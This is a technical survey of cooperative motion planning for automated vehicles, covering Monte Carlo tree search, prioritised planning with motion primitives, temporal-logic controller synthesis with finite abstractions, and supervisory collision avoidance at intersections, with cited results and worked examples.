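Suppose a car has to leave a ramp that is about to end and enter a lane with one car slightly ahead of it and another slightly behind. Each car can accelerate, brake, continue unchanged, or change lane to the left or right, so there are 125 joint actions at every decision point. Monte Carlo tree search explores them in many short trials, called iterations, each with four phases.

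Selection starts at the root. The search picks an action for each car, follows the branch for that joint action to the next node, and repeats this until it picks a joint action that has no branch yet. Expansion adds a node for that joint action, for example the merging car accelerating while the rear car brakes. Simulation continues from the new node with random actions for all the cars up to the planning horizon, and adds up the rewards, with large deductions for a collision. Backpropagation updates the average reward of every action along the path back to the root.

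These averages guide the next selection. At a node that the search has visited $N$ times, let $N_i(a)$ be the number of times it picked action $a$ for car $i$, and $Q_i(a)$ the average total reward that followed. The search tries each of the car's actions once and afterwards picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q_i(a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N_i(a)}}$$

The first term is larger for actions that have done well, the second is larger for actions with few trials, and the constant $c$ sets the balance. This rule is called UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds for trees". Suppose $c = 1$ and the merging car has accelerated 12 times with an average of 0.6 and braked 8 times with an average of 0.5. The formula gives 1.10 for accelerating and 1.11 for braking, so the car brakes in the next iteration even though braking has a lower average. If this iteration scores only 0.2, the average for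 braking falls to 0.47 and its value to 1.05, and the search returns to accelerating.

When the computing budget runs out, the car takes whichever first action has the best average or the most visits, and a new search starts from the resulting situation. Sampling visits poor branches less often but, unlike branch and bound, never rules them out. It can stop at any time, but a few unlucky simulations may make it miss the only good plan.

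### A separate record for each car

Decoupled search keeps an average for each action of each car, 15 in total. Keeping one for each of the 125 joint actions would bring back the exponential growth. Separate averages also suit cars that cannot communicate, since each car can choose only its own action.

However, an average no longer shows what the other cars did. Suppose the merging car gains 1 by accelerating if the rear car brakes and loses 1 if it doesn't. As long as the rear car brakes in half of the iterations, accelerating averages 0, the same reward as waiting on the ramp. The average improves only once the search has found that the rear car gets a higher reward by braking.

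Braking does pay if the rear car's reward includes the merging car's. In Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner (2018), *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search*, car $i$ receives its own reward $r_i$ plus a share of everyone else's:

$$r_i + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

A selfish car has $\lambda = 0$, and a fully cooperative one has $\lambda = 1$. Each car runs its own search and assumes that the others have the same reward function.

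In *Tactical Cooperative Planning for Autonomous Vehicles using MCTS*, Lenz, Kessler and Knoll (2016) had already used a cooperative cost function for highway merging without radio contact. According to Kurzer and colleagues, up to three vehicles interacted directly with the ego vehicle in the 2016 paper's three merge scenarios. The remaining traffic followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. A plan could contain only one lane change.

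To plan further ahead, Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner group actions into four macro-actions: overtake, merge in, make room, and reach the desired speed. Each has a start and an end condition. For example, overtaking can begin behind a slower vehicle if there is a lane to the left, and ends ahead of that vehicle. The search selects both the macro-action and the accelerations and lane changes that carry it out.

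In one test, three cars drive 20 m apart at 15 m/s, and the two at the back have higher target speeds. With up to 20 steps of 2 seconds each, the joint tree has about 9 × 10⁴¹ complete plans. After 2,000 iterations, the search had found a plan in which the rear car moves over two lanes and passes both others, the middle car moves over one lane and passes the front car, and the front car makes room.

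In another test, parked vehicles blocked both outer lanes. Without macro-actions, the results got worse as the horizon grew, because long random simulations usually end in a crash. Almost every first action therefore looked bad, and the car braked to a standstill. Rewards were higher with macro-actions once the search had more than about 100 iterations. The paper gives no success rates or run times.

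### Success rates with up to eight cars

Five fixed actions are too coarse for squeezing past a parked car. In Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner (2018), *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, an action can be any combination of a change in speed and a sideways shift. The search starts with a few combinations at each node and adds more as it visits the node more often. In a merge with three moving cars, a planner that modelled the other two as holding their speed brought the merging car almost to a stop. When it modelled them as cooperating, one sped up slightly, the other slowed down slightly, and the merging car needed little braking.

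Real drivers may not open the gap, in which case the planner has to find a new plan at its next step, while there is still room to stop. The version with macro-actions did this in a test at a bottleneck, where an oncoming car held its speed and never reacted, but the test had only one such car.

Kurzer (2023), in *Search and Learn*, a doctoral thesis, measured the continuous version on 15 scenarios with two to eight cars, each with 250 random seeds. A run succeeds if no car collides, leaves the road or needs a movement that it cannot physically perform. On the first 12 scenarios, which include lane changes, merges and overtaking, the success rate was 92 per cent with 160 iterations and 97 per cent with 1,280. The table compares one of these 12, a merge, with the remaining three scenarios, which are harder:

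| Scenario | 20 iterations | 160 iterations | 1,280 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car merging, five-vehicle scenario | 36% | 75% | 91% |
| Narrow passage with a gap and oncoming traffic | 12% | 41% | 70% |
| Obstacle maze, four cars | 8% | 35% | 54% |
| Obstacle maze, eight cars | 0% | 3% | 12% |

More iterations help, but with eight cars in the maze, doubling them from 640 to 1,280 added only 3 percentage points to the success rate. Running 64 searches in parallel and combining their results added about 60 points in the same scenario at 320 iterations, but in the same experiment the success rate for overtaking against oncoming traffic fell by 26 points. Drawing new actions to replace undrivable ones, instead of keeping them, also raised the success rate at 1,280 iterations from 45 to 86 per cent, averaged over all 15 scenarios.

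Kurzer measures safety but does not guarantee it. Its 3 per cent failure rate on the easier scenarios would be unacceptable in a driving system, even for rare situations. A failed search does not show that no plan exists, since the same search often finds one with more iterations. With eight cars, most iterations explore parts of the tree far from any solution. Kurzer describes separate work in which a neural network steers the search towards promising actions, which improved results when few iterations were allowed.

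### Discarding manoeuvres before the search

Many joint actions belong to manoeuvres that cannot succeed. *Kooperative Bewegungsplanung autonomer Fahrzeuge unter Verwendung von Manöver-Templates* ("cooperative motion planning of autonomous vehicles using manoeuvre templates"; Manzinger, Leibold and Althoff, 2017) tests whole manoeuvres before planning any in detail. It uses templates that engineers write in advance. Each template combines a motion model of the cars with conditions for the beginning, course and end of a manoeuvre.

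In the main example, a car approaches an obstacle too fast to stop, and two cars in the next lane can cooperate. The program has four templates. It drops one that needs a different number of cars, and another because the rear car in the next lane cannot brake hard enough to let the endangered car in. It picks the remaining template with the lower cost, in which the rear car changes lanes too and the front car accelerates to open a gap.

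Proving that a template cannot work would be difficult with an exact model of each car. Manzinger and colleagues therefore give the cars more freedom than they really have. Tyre grip normally limits braking and steering together, but in their model a car can do both at full strength. With a grip of 0.8, this can amount to 11.1 m/s², when real tyres manage 7.8. The derivation also shrinks the cars to points. If $Z$ is the set of solutions for the real cars and $Z'$ the set for the simplified ones, then

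$$Z \subseteq Z' \qquad\text{and so}\qquad Z' = \varnothing \;\Rightarrow\; Z = \varnothing$$

A manoeuvre that fails even with the extra freedom must fail in reality. The optimistic abstraction of Saoud and colleagues relies on the same argument.

The simplified model also makes the test fast. For merging between two cars, the front car should accelerate as hard as possible throughout and the rear car should brake as hard as possible. The merging car should always use full acceleration or full braking, with at most one switch between them. The program then only has to find the time of this switch and the moment to start swerving, which it does by binary search. In numerical examples, the method shortened the computing time for cooperative manoeuvres.

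The proof assumes that the road is straight, that cars outside the group stay in their lane, and that the optimal controls have a regular form in which each constraint becomes active at most once. A template that passes the test may still be impossible for real cars, so the motion planner has to check it afterwards. If every template fails, a manoeuvre outside the templates may still work, so the planner searches without them.

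### Building plans from prepared pieces

Prioritised planning, which Frese used as a baseline, avoids the joint tree by planning one car at a time. *Prioritized Trajectory Planning for Networked Vehicles Using Motion Primitives* (Scheffe, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2024) developed it for connected vehicles that replan at every time step.

A motion primitive is a short trajectory that the designers compute in advance. It lasts one time step and leads from one combination of speed and steering angle to another. These combinations are the states of an automaton, and the primitives are its transitions. A left turn at a given speed has the same shape anywhere on the road, so the planner only has to shift and rotate the primitive into place. The designers can use equations of motion of any complexity, because the planner doesn't have to solve them while the car is driving.

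Every plan has to end in a state where the car can remain, such as a standstill, which rules out the dead ends that Frese's tree allows. If the next search finds nothing, the car can always safely continue its previous plan and then stay where it is. Scheffe and colleagues prove this property, called recursive feasibility, for a single car and for the whole group, even if priorities change between steps. The proof covers the modelled cars as long as they follow their announced plans.

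### Which cars have to wait

Two cars need to coordinate only if they could collide within the planning horizon. The planner uses the automaton to find every place a car could reach by each time step, and links two cars if these areas overlap at the same time. The links form a coupling graph. Priorities then give each link a direction, and the car with lower priority waits for the other's plan. Unlinked cars can plan at the same time if neither is waiting for another car's plan. For example, if car 1 is linked to cars 2 and 3, and cars 2 and 3 are both linked to car 4, then car 1 can plan first, cars 2 and 3 together, and car 4 last, which takes three rounds instead of four.

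The graph also reveals that many of the $M!$ orders are equivalent. In Scheffe, Kahle and Alrifaee (2025), *Simultaneous Computation with Multiple Prioritizations in Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, whose final version appeared in August 2026, the number of distinct orders is at most

$$\prod_{i}\,(d_i + 1)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of links of car $i$. For ten cars in a lane, each linked only to its neighbours, the product is 26,244, compared with 3,628,800 ways to put ten cars in order. The true number is just 512, because only the directions of the nine links matter.

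Letting priorities change at every time step solves some problems that no fixed order can solve. Scheffe and colleagues prove that prioritised planning still misses some solutions, because the car with the highest priority never gives up its own best action to make room for the others. A joint plan may therefore exist even when the search fails. Changing priorities can also make a car slow down unnecessarily, if it begins to brake for another car and their priorities then flip. In Scheffe and colleagues' simulations, constant priorities sometimes gave better results than changing ones.

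### Trying several orders at once

While one group of cars plans, the others are idle. Scheffe, Kahle and Alrifaee use this idle time to test other orders. With three groups A, B and C, the schedule might look like this:

| Order tested | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | C |
| B, C, A | B | C | A |
| C, A, B | C | A | B |

Each group appears once in every row and once in every column, so no car has to compute two plans in the same round. At the end, the cars exchange the costs of their plans and adopt the order with the lowest total. The schedule covers only three of the six possible orders, and this share shrinks quickly with more groups. With four groups, the cars can test only four of 24 orders. They can carry the best order over to the next time step and compare it with new ones, so the choice can improve over time.

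The simulated road network has an intersection, a highway and ramps. The next table shows the share of 50 random starts from which traffic ran for 7 seconds without deadlock. A deadlock is a standstill that planning one car at a time cannot resolve.

| Vehicles | Constant order | Random order at each step | Several orders at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 94% | 94% | 100% |
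| 15 | 82% | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 54% | 60% | 86% |

With five and ten vehicles, the total cost was within 1 per cent of the result from testing every distinct order. With 15 and 20, testing every order did not finish in a reasonable time. Deadlocked cars are stuck but have not crashed, so these percentages measure progress rather than safety. Kurzer's success rates count collisions. The eight cars in the obstacle maze get in each other's way far more than 20 cars spread over a road network.

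### Limiting the number of rounds

Cars that are close together tend to form long chains of links, and each link may add a round. In simulations with 20 vehicles, the longest sequence had 11 rounds. If all the cars planned at once, planning would take one round, but no car would have the others' new plans. The usual workaround is to assume that the others will follow their plans from the previous step. In a test with three cars at an intersection, this assumption led to a collision.

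In *Limiting Computation Levels in Prioritized Trajectory Planning with Safety Guarantees*, Xu, Scheffe and Alrifaee (2024) instead make the lower-priority car avoid every place the other car could reach. This rules out a collision whatever the other car plans, much as a winning strategy covers every move of the environment, but it wastes space. In the intersection test, one car stopped before the crossing just because another might have used it.

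Xu and colleagues therefore combine the two ways of planning. Where possible, cars that could collide soonest plan in sequence and avoid only each other's planned paths. The stricter rule applies between groups. When planning was limited to four rounds, the 20 vehicles had the same median speed as with no limit, about 10 per cent higher than when all of them planned at once. The guarantee assumes that messages arrive without delay.

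### From simulation to laboratory vehicles

In the 2025 simulations, one car's search takes about 18 milliseconds, and the cars plan again every 200 milliseconds. Eleven full rounds would take 198 milliseconds, leaving almost no time for communication. Some searches finish early because a blocked car has few options, and planning stayed within the time step in all of the simulations, which ran on a laptop. In the worst case, all 20 cars would have to plan one after another, which would exceed the time step.

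For the laboratory experiment, Scheffe and colleagues used ten vehicles, each with its own computer, and limited planning to two rounds. The median planning time was 72 milliseconds and the maximum was 111. Messages between the computers took a median of 5 milliseconds over a wired network. When the team connected 20 computers in the same way for a simulation, testing several orders at once raised the longest communication time to 157 milliseconds, most of a time step. They attribute this to inefficient software. Radio links between moving cars would probably be slower than the wired network.

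All the vehicles, 20 in simulation and ten in the laboratory, were automated and connected. A human driver does not announce a plan, so the other cars would have to predict one or keep clear of everywhere the driver might go.

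## Dividing vehicle dynamics into finitely many states

A car among human drivers needs a strategy that covers whatever they may do, and synthesis can compute one only from a finite model of the car's continuous motion. In *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning*, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray (2010) describe how to get from equations of motion to a working controller. They published a journal version in 2012 and reviewed the wider family of techniques in *Synthesis of Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2013). The TuLiP (Temporal Logic Planning) toolbox automates the main steps.

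### From a moving car to three states

A small model from Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, is enough to show how the division works. A car creeps along a path and must not pass its end until another program has planned the next path. Let $p$ be the car's position in metres, negative before the end of the path and positive after it, $v$ its speed and $a$ its acceleration. One step lasts 2 seconds:

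$$p' = p + 2v + 2a, \qquad v' = v + 2a, \qquad -0.5 \leq a \leq 0.5$$

Consider only the last 2 m of the path and speeds up to 1 m/s. A car that brakes to a standstill in one step comes to rest at $p + v$. From −1.5 m at 1 m/s it stops at −0.5 m, just in time. From −0.5 m at the same speed it stops half a metre too late. This suggests three cells:

- **can wait**, where $p + v < 0$
- **must cross**, where $p < 0$ but $p + v \geq 0$
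- **past**, where $p \geq 0$

From anywhere in "can wait", the controller can either stop the car to keep it in that state or take it past the end within two steps. For example, a car standing at −2 m speeds up to 0.5 m/s and reaches −1.5 m, then speeds up to 1 m/s and reaches the end. From "must cross", every action leads to "past". The abstraction therefore has three states and four transitions, if the car can also remain in "past".

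These transitions differ from the rows of the five-cell table for the gap, which listed everything that might happen under a given action. Here a transition is a promise that the controller can bring the car from one cell to the other. For a single step, the promise reads

$$\text{for every } x \in q \text{ there is a } u \text{ such that for every } d:\quad F(x,u,d) \in q'$$

where $x$ is the car's state, $u$ the control input and $d$ the disturbance. The controller may choose a different input at each point of the cell, but it has to choose before it knows the disturbance. If a transition takes several steps, the car must also stay inside the two cells on the way. TuLiP tests each pair of cells by solving a short reachability problem of this kind.

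If the abstraction had put the whole last 2 m into one cell, waiting would not have been a valid transition, because the car cannot wait if it is at −0.5 m and moving at 1 m/s. The boundary between the cells runs diagonally through the plane of positions and speeds, so a rectangular grid needs many small rectangles to approximate it.

### A requirement as a game

Once the model is finite, the amount of computation synthesis needs depends on the requirement. For arbitrary LTL formulas the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989. In the worst case, the computing time grows doubly exponentially with the length $n$ of the formula, roughly like $2^{2^n}$, which is about 4 billion for $n = 5$ and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for $n = 6$.

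TuLiP accepts only a part of LTL called GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1", for which Krook gives the form

$$\Big(\psi^e_{\text{init}} \wedge \Box\psi^e_{\text{safe}} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{m} \Box\Diamond\psi^e_i\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \Big(\psi^s_{\text{init}} \wedge \Box\psi^s_{\text{safe}} \wedge \bigwedge_{j=1}^{n} \Box\Diamond\psi^s_j\Big)$$

The left side states the assumptions about the environment, and the right side states the guarantees of the controller. Each side has an initial condition, a rule that holds at every step, and a list of conditions that must hold infinitely often ($\Box\Diamond$). The rules may use the operator $\bigcirc$, which refers to the next step.

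For the creeping car, let $c$ mean that the next path is ready. The requirement becomes

$$\Box(c \rightarrow \bigcirc c) \wedge \Box\Diamond c \;\rightarrow\; \Box(\text{past} \rightarrow c) \wedge \Box\Diamond\,\text{past}$$

If the next path eventually becomes ready and stays ready, the car must pass the end, but not before the next path is ready. The environment first determines whether $c$ holds, and then the controller picks a transition. A car in "must cross" loses if the path is not ready. A car in "can wait" wins by waiting until $c$ holds and then crossing. If the path never becomes ready, the car waits forever, which is acceptable because the environment has violated the assumption that the path will become ready.

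The algorithm that finds such strategies nests three loops of the kind used for safety. The innermost loop finds states where the controller can wait safely while some assumption remains unfulfilled, as the car does while $c$ is false. The middle loop adds states from which the controller can get closer to its current goal. The outermost loop discards states from which the controller could reach one goal but not continue to the next. With $N$ states, the algorithm takes on the order of $mnN^2$ operations on sets of states, which is polynomial in $N$, as it was for the safety loop.

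Some driving requirements have to be changed to fit the GR(1) form. In one of Krook's planning problems, a vehicle must either reach its destination again and again or eventually stop safely and stay stopped. GR(1) has no direct way to express "eventually always stopped", so Krook replaced it with the conditions that the vehicle is safely stopped again and again and that it never leaves a safe stop. This version is stricter because it forbids the vehicle to stop safely, drive on and stop for good later, but a safe stop was meant to be permanent anyway.

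Synthesis can also show that no strategy exists because the rules conflict. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One rule is to leave a gap of 1 m when passing a parked vehicle, and another is never to cross a solid double white line. If a vehicle is parked in a narrow lane beside such a line, a car can obey both rules only by waiting behind it indefinitely, so it cannot also meet a requirement to make progress.

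### Cutting a long drive into short problems

Even a polynomial algorithm is too slow if the model covers the whole trip. Suppose a road has two lanes and 100 segments, giving 200 cells, each of which may contain an obstacle. Including the car's own position, the model has $200 \times 2^{200}$ states, or about $3 \times 10^{62}$. The receding-horizon method of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues solves a series of small games instead.

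The method sorts the states into layers $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$ by their distance from the goal, with the goal itself in $W_0$. For each layer $W_i$ it sets a nearer layer $W_{h(i)}$ as the intermediate target and solves a game with the requirement

$$\big(x \in W_i \,\wedge\, \Phi \,\wedge\, \text{assumptions}\big) \;\rightarrow\; \big(\text{safety} \,\wedge\, \Diamond(x \in W_{h(i)}) \,\wedge\, \Box\Phi\big)$$

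The invariant $\Phi$ connects the short problems. Each game is solved assuming that $\Phi$ holds at the start, and the solution must keep it true throughout. If $\Phi$ holds when the trip begins, it therefore holds whenever the controller switches to the next game, and that game has a solution. Each game brings the car to a layer nearer $W_0$, so the car reaches $W_0$ after finitely many games. If there are several goals, the controller pursues them in turn.

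Without the invariant, a short plan could satisfy its own requirement but make the next one impossible to satisfy. Suppose a game ends 10 m before a crossing that may be blocked. A car that arrives there at 60 km/h needs about 17 m to stop, even when braking at 8 m/s², whereas at 40 km/h it needs less than 8 m. The invariant therefore has to exclude the higher speed, just as the safe set in the gap example excluded states from which the system could not stay safe.

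The designer can compute $\Phi$ by starting with no restriction. If some short game has no solution from certain states, the designer strengthens $\Phi$ to exclude those states and repeats the computation. It ends when every game has a solution, or fails if $\Phi$ excludes the state in which the car starts. As with coarse cells, a failure does not prove that the trip is impossible, because longer horizons or a different choice of layers might work.

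If the car needs to consider only four segments at a time, each short game on the example road has 8 positions for the car and $2^8$ arrangements of obstacles, for a total of 2,048 states. On a uniform road the same solution works everywhere, so the length of the trip hardly matters.

Shortening the horizon helps only if it leaves out some of the cars. Here the interacting cars are all in the same four segments, so their number matters as much as before. If each of six cars can be in any of eight cells and five speed bands, the short game has $40^6$, or about 4 billion, states.

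A goal generator chooses the intermediate targets, a trajectory planner solves the current short problem, and a continuous controller steers the car from cell to cell. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues demonstrated this combination in a simulation of an autonomous vehicle on city streets. In their system, if the planner fails, for example because a road is blocked in a way that the assumptions rule out, it reports the failure and the goal generator looks for another route. Raman, Fält and colleagues later moved the choice of horizon to run time in *Online Horizon Selection in Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (2015).

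### A disputed abstraction relation

The guarantee for the real car depends on the link between its continuous motion and the abstract states. Damm, Finkbeiner and Rakow (2016) write in *What You Really Need To Know About Your Neighbor* that the two-level approach of the 2012 paper "suffers from a flaw in constructing the abstraction relation". They make this claim in one clause of a review of related work, and do not identify the faulty step or give a counterexample.

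A correct relation has to satisfy several conditions, and an error in any of them would break the guarantee without affecting the solution of the game:

- All states in a cell agree on every proposition in the requirement. A cell that extends across the end of the path cannot say whether the car has passed it.
- The controller can carry out every transition from every state in the cell, against every disturbance.
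- A transition may end anywhere in the target cell, so the next transition has to work from all of it.
- The environment in the model can change as often as the real one.

The last condition is easy to overlook when a transition takes several steps. In the example, crossing the end of the path can take 4 seconds, which is harmless because the next path stays ready once it becomes ready. If $c$ instead meant that a traffic light is green, the light could turn red after 2 seconds, and the model would need a state for a car that has set off but could still stop.

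A planner can fail when it relies on a transition that the vehicle cannot carry out. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a real vehicle that had to make a tight turn into traffic on a main road with a concrete barrier beside it. Its planner produced a path with a sharp turn, but another component limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering. The car drifted off the path towards the barrier. A safety system then slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of the intersection even though each component worked as designed. An abstraction that included the steering limit would not have contained the turn at that speed.

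Damm and colleagues also object that the decomposition in the 2013 review had already appeared in a paper Damm published with other co-authors. They point out that their own earlier abstractions cover nonlinear dynamics as well, which TuLiP's did not.

### Cells for uncertain measurements

So far we have assumed that the controller knows exactly which cell the car is in. With a sensor error of up to 1 m, however, a measured gap of 10.5 m may really be 9.5 m. In *Synthesis of Correct-by-construction Control Protocols for Hybrid Systems Using Partial State Information* (2014), Mickelin, Ozay and Murray dealt with this uncertainty before building the finite model. This avoids having to define each abstract state as the set of all cells that fit the measurements so far. A model with 280 cells has up to $2^{280}$ such sets.

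An observer is a program that estimates the state from measurements and past control inputs. If the estimation error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the designer can shrink every cell by $\varepsilon$ on all sides, so that whenever the estimate is in a shrunken cell, the true state is in the original one. With $\varepsilon = 1$ m, the gap cell from 10 to 20 m becomes 11 to 19 m, and the controller has to move the estimate from one shrunken cell to another without letting it come to rest in the 2 m strip between them. TuLiP can then solve the game as if the estimate were the true state.

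The error stays below $\varepsilon$ if it starts there and

$$\|A - LC\|\,\varepsilon + \bar w \;\leq\; \varepsilon$$

Here $A$ describes how the state develops by itself, $C$ describes which parts of the state the sensors measure, $L$ sets how strongly the observer corrects its estimate, and $\bar w$ is the largest effect of a disturbance. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest row sum of absolute values in a matrix. In one example, a robot patrols six squares and measures only its horizontal position. With a norm of 0.65, an initial error of 0.25 and disturbances of up to 0.05, the left side is about 0.21, so the error can't grow beyond 0.25.

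The robot does not need a vertical measurement because its dynamics shrink any vertical error by 35 per cent per step. But if a car measures only the gap ahead and has to infer the closing speed, nothing shrinks an error in that speed, so the norm in this condition is at least 1 whatever the observer does. The condition can hold if the car also measures the closing speed, with radar, for example.

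Sensor errors also limit how fine the cells can be. A cell narrower than $2\varepsilon$ disappears when it shrinks by the error $\varepsilon$ on each side, so with an error of 1 m the gap cells must be more than 2 m wide. Refining the cells therefore cannot remove all of the caution in the strategy.

Mickelin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an aircraft's air system with two measured temperatures and an unmeasured pressure. The estimation errors never exceeded their initial values. Damm and colleagues note that the approach doesn't cover cooperative manoeuvres. A related extension, *Observer-based correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2015), computes controllers for linear systems from partial measurements, with a bound on their accuracy.

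### Tactical planners for a single car

Engineers often write tactical planners by hand, as state machines with a few states and rules for switching between them. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how a planner with fewer than five states can grow, as special cases come up, into three interacting machines with more than 20 states each, which together have over 8,000 combinations of states. Synthesis is meant to replace this manual work, and Krook tried it with two tools, TuLiP and Supremica.

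TuLiP produces one definite output for every situation, while Supremica produces a supervisor, which forbids only the actions that would lead to a violation. A supervisor can therefore act as a safety layer over another planner, but it guarantees only that the car can still reach its destination. TuLiP can guarantee that the car does reach it. However, a definite output can mislead the designer, because a TuLiP planner may happen to behave well in a way that no requirement specifies, then lose this behaviour when someone adds an unrelated requirement and reruns the synthesis.

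Krook found that computed planners become hard to understand beyond about 20 states. The attempt to repair the lane-change module, which ended up restricting the module's inputs, first produced a supervisor with 700 states in its simplest form. The mistake became visible only when Supremica expressed the result as conditions added to the existing model. Correctness by construction is also of little use if the requirement does not match what the designer intended, and in another case, inspecting the planners revealed errors in both the requirements and the environment model.

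For a planner that brings a vehicle to a safe stop, Krook left out positions and speeds. The model treats a whole path as one state and tracks only whether the vehicle is driving or stopped on it. This keeps the planner small and independent of the path's length, unlike the planner for two cars on a circular road. But the model assumes that the vehicle can always stop before the path ends, and this needs a separate proof. If that proof takes too much work, synthesis loses most of its advantage.

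### Letting an algorithm choose the cells

An algorithm can generate the cells, without relying on a grid or the designer's intuition, by starting with the coarsest division that the requirement allows and splitting cells only where necessary. For the creeping car, now with Krook's full range of speeds up to 2 m/s, the starting division has two cells, one before the end of the path and one after it.

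Under the classical criterion, bisimulation, two states may share a cell if they satisfy the same propositions and every step from one has a matching step from the other into the same cell. The algorithm picks a target cell, computes which states can reach it in one step, and splits every cell in which only some states can. A car at −3 m and 1.5 m/s can pass the end in the next step, but a car at −3 m and 0.5 m/s cannot, so the algorithm puts them in different cells. Later rounds separate cars that need two steps from cars that need three, and so on.

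The resulting abstraction preserves every LTL requirement. But for Krook's example of a single slow car with two coordinates, it had too many cells to be useful, even though the algorithm stopped once new splits produced only very small pieces.

Most requirements do not depend on the exact number of steps. Stutter bisimulation ignores how long the car stays in a cell and compares only the order in which it can visit cells. Both cars at −3 m can either stop before the end or pass it, so they can share a cell. A car at −1 m and 2 m/s has to pass the end, so it needs a different cell, just as "must cross" was separate from "can wait". Krook's division by this criterion is much coarser. Krook also developed a robust version that allows for disturbances and tested it on a robot navigation problem.

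The drawback is that an abstract step no longer has a fixed duration. It may stand for one real step or a hundred, so requirements cannot refer to the next step, and turning the abstract strategy into a controller takes more work. This is a more serious problem with several vehicles, because whether a car fits into a gap depends on where the other cars are at the same moment, and two abstract models that run at different and variable speeds do not contain this information.

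### Verified manoeuvres instead of cells

A manoeuvre automaton divides the car's behaviour rather than its state space. Its states are manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane at 25 m/s, changing to the left lane or braking to a stop, and its transitions define which manoeuvres may follow each other and in what order. Scheffe and colleagues' planner uses a similar automaton whose transitions are the motion primitives. For a formal guarantee, each manoeuvre also needs a proof that covers disturbances and tracking errors.

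Reachability analysis supplies this proof. For a manoeuvre $m$ with a feedback controller, it computes a set that contains every state the car could reach from a starting set $X_m$. If all possible final states lie in a set $Y_m$, another manoeuvre $m'$ can safely follow whenever

$$Y_m \subseteq X_{m'}$$

For example, suppose a lane change may start up to 0.3 m from the centre of the lane, and the analysis shows that it ends at most 0.2 m from the centre of the next one. Another lane change can then follow directly. If the first could end 0.4 m from the centre, the car would first need a manoeuvre that brings it back towards the centre. This is the same condition that a correct abstract transition must meet, but it applies to a few dozen manoeuvres instead of every pair of neighbouring cells.

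Like motion primitives, verified manoeuvres can be based on a detailed model of the car and used anywhere on a flat road. An automaton with 30 manoeuvres therefore has 30 states, however long the road is. As with the manoeuvre templates, the car may have a safe option that is not in the library.

The automaton's only information for avoiding other vehicles is the space that a manoeuvre may occupy. The planner still has to compare this space with where the other vehicles might be. The number of joint choices still multiplies with each cooperating car, and the game against drivers outside the group still needs a model of their positions and speeds.

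### How many cars fit into a grid

Recent work on grid abstractions still uses small driving examples. The 2026 car-following study by Saoud and colleagues used at most three coordinates, which were the gap between two cars and the speed of each. A lane of $M$ cars has $M$ speeds and $M-1$ gaps, or $2M-1$ coordinates. With 20 cells per coordinate, this gives 8,000 cells for two cars, 3.2 million for three, 1.28 billion for four and about 500 billion for five.

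The successors of each cell must also be stored. If an action can lead to two neighbouring cells along each coordinate, a cell has up to 32 successors per action for three cars and 128 for four. With five actions, the lists have about 500 million entries for three cars and 800 billion for four. An ordinary grid at this resolution can therefore handle three cars. Four would need a method that stores successors more compactly, and every pass of the loop would still cover more than a billion cells.

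Twenty cells per coordinate is also coarse, since it would divide a gap of up to 100 m into cells 5 m wide. At 60 cells per coordinate, close to the resolution at which Saoud and colleagues' speed grid became accurate, a grid for three cars has 780 million cells and one for four cars has 2.8 trillion. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer's lower bound suggests that better-shaped cells would not reduce these numbers much.

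A lane change in which a car moves between two others involves at least three vehicles, or four if there is also a car ahead of it in its original lane. An ordinary grid can therefore handle problems only up to about the size of a single lane change. Larger problems need either a model that doesn't track individual cars, such as one that counts the vehicles on each stretch of road, or a requirement that applies only when cars share a particular place.

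## Merging at a shared point as a scheduling problem

Cars on different paths can collide only where the paths meet. This shared stretch is called a conflict area, and usually no two cars may be inside it at the same time. A planner for a crossing or a merge therefore has to decide when each car uses the conflict area, but it doesn't need to track every gap between every pair of cars.

### Overriding drivers only when necessary

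A supervisor is a central computer that lets people drive but can override them, whereas many intersection controllers operate every car until it has crossed. Ten times a second, the supervisor receives every car's position, speed and pedal input by radio and predicts where the cars will be one step later if the drivers carry on as they are. If the cars could still avoid each other from there, the drivers keep control. Otherwise the supervisor operates the throttle and brakes for that step.

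A supervisor is least restrictive if it intervenes only when the drivers' inputs would make a collision unavoidable. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (Ahn, Rizzi and colleagues, 2016) points out that supervising drivers this way is harder than planning for automated cars. An automated car needs only one safe plan and can overlook the others, but a supervisor that overlooks a safe plan overrides a driver who was in no danger.

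Dallal, Colombo, Del Vecchio and Lafortune (2013) computed such a supervisor from a finite abstraction in *Supervisory Control for Collision Avoidance in Vehicular Networks Using Discrete Event Abstractions*. Each car follows a fixed path, so its position is a single number, and the supervisor's command sets its speed directly. The cells are sized so that every command moves the car by a whole number of cells, and rounding therefore adds no false transitions. For example, at speeds of 5, 10 and 15 m/s with half-second steps, a car moves 2.5, 5 or 7.5 m per step, which is one, two or three cells if each cell is 2.5 m long.

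The abstraction models disturbances and the movements of uncontrolled cars as events that the supervisor cannot prevent, like the adversary's moves in the five-cell game. The supervisor forbids a joint command if these events could then force a collision, or if the cars could get stuck and never cross. It allows every other joint command, so it is the least restrictive supervisor for this discretisation.

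The model leaves out acceleration, so a car can go from 15 to 5 m/s in one step. Its states still combine the positions of all the cars. A 100 m approach divided into 2.5 m cells has 40 cells, which gives 2.56 million states for four cars and about 4.1 billion for six. Leaving out speeds and lanes lets the model handle a few more cars than the grids for car following could, but the number of states grows as steeply as before.

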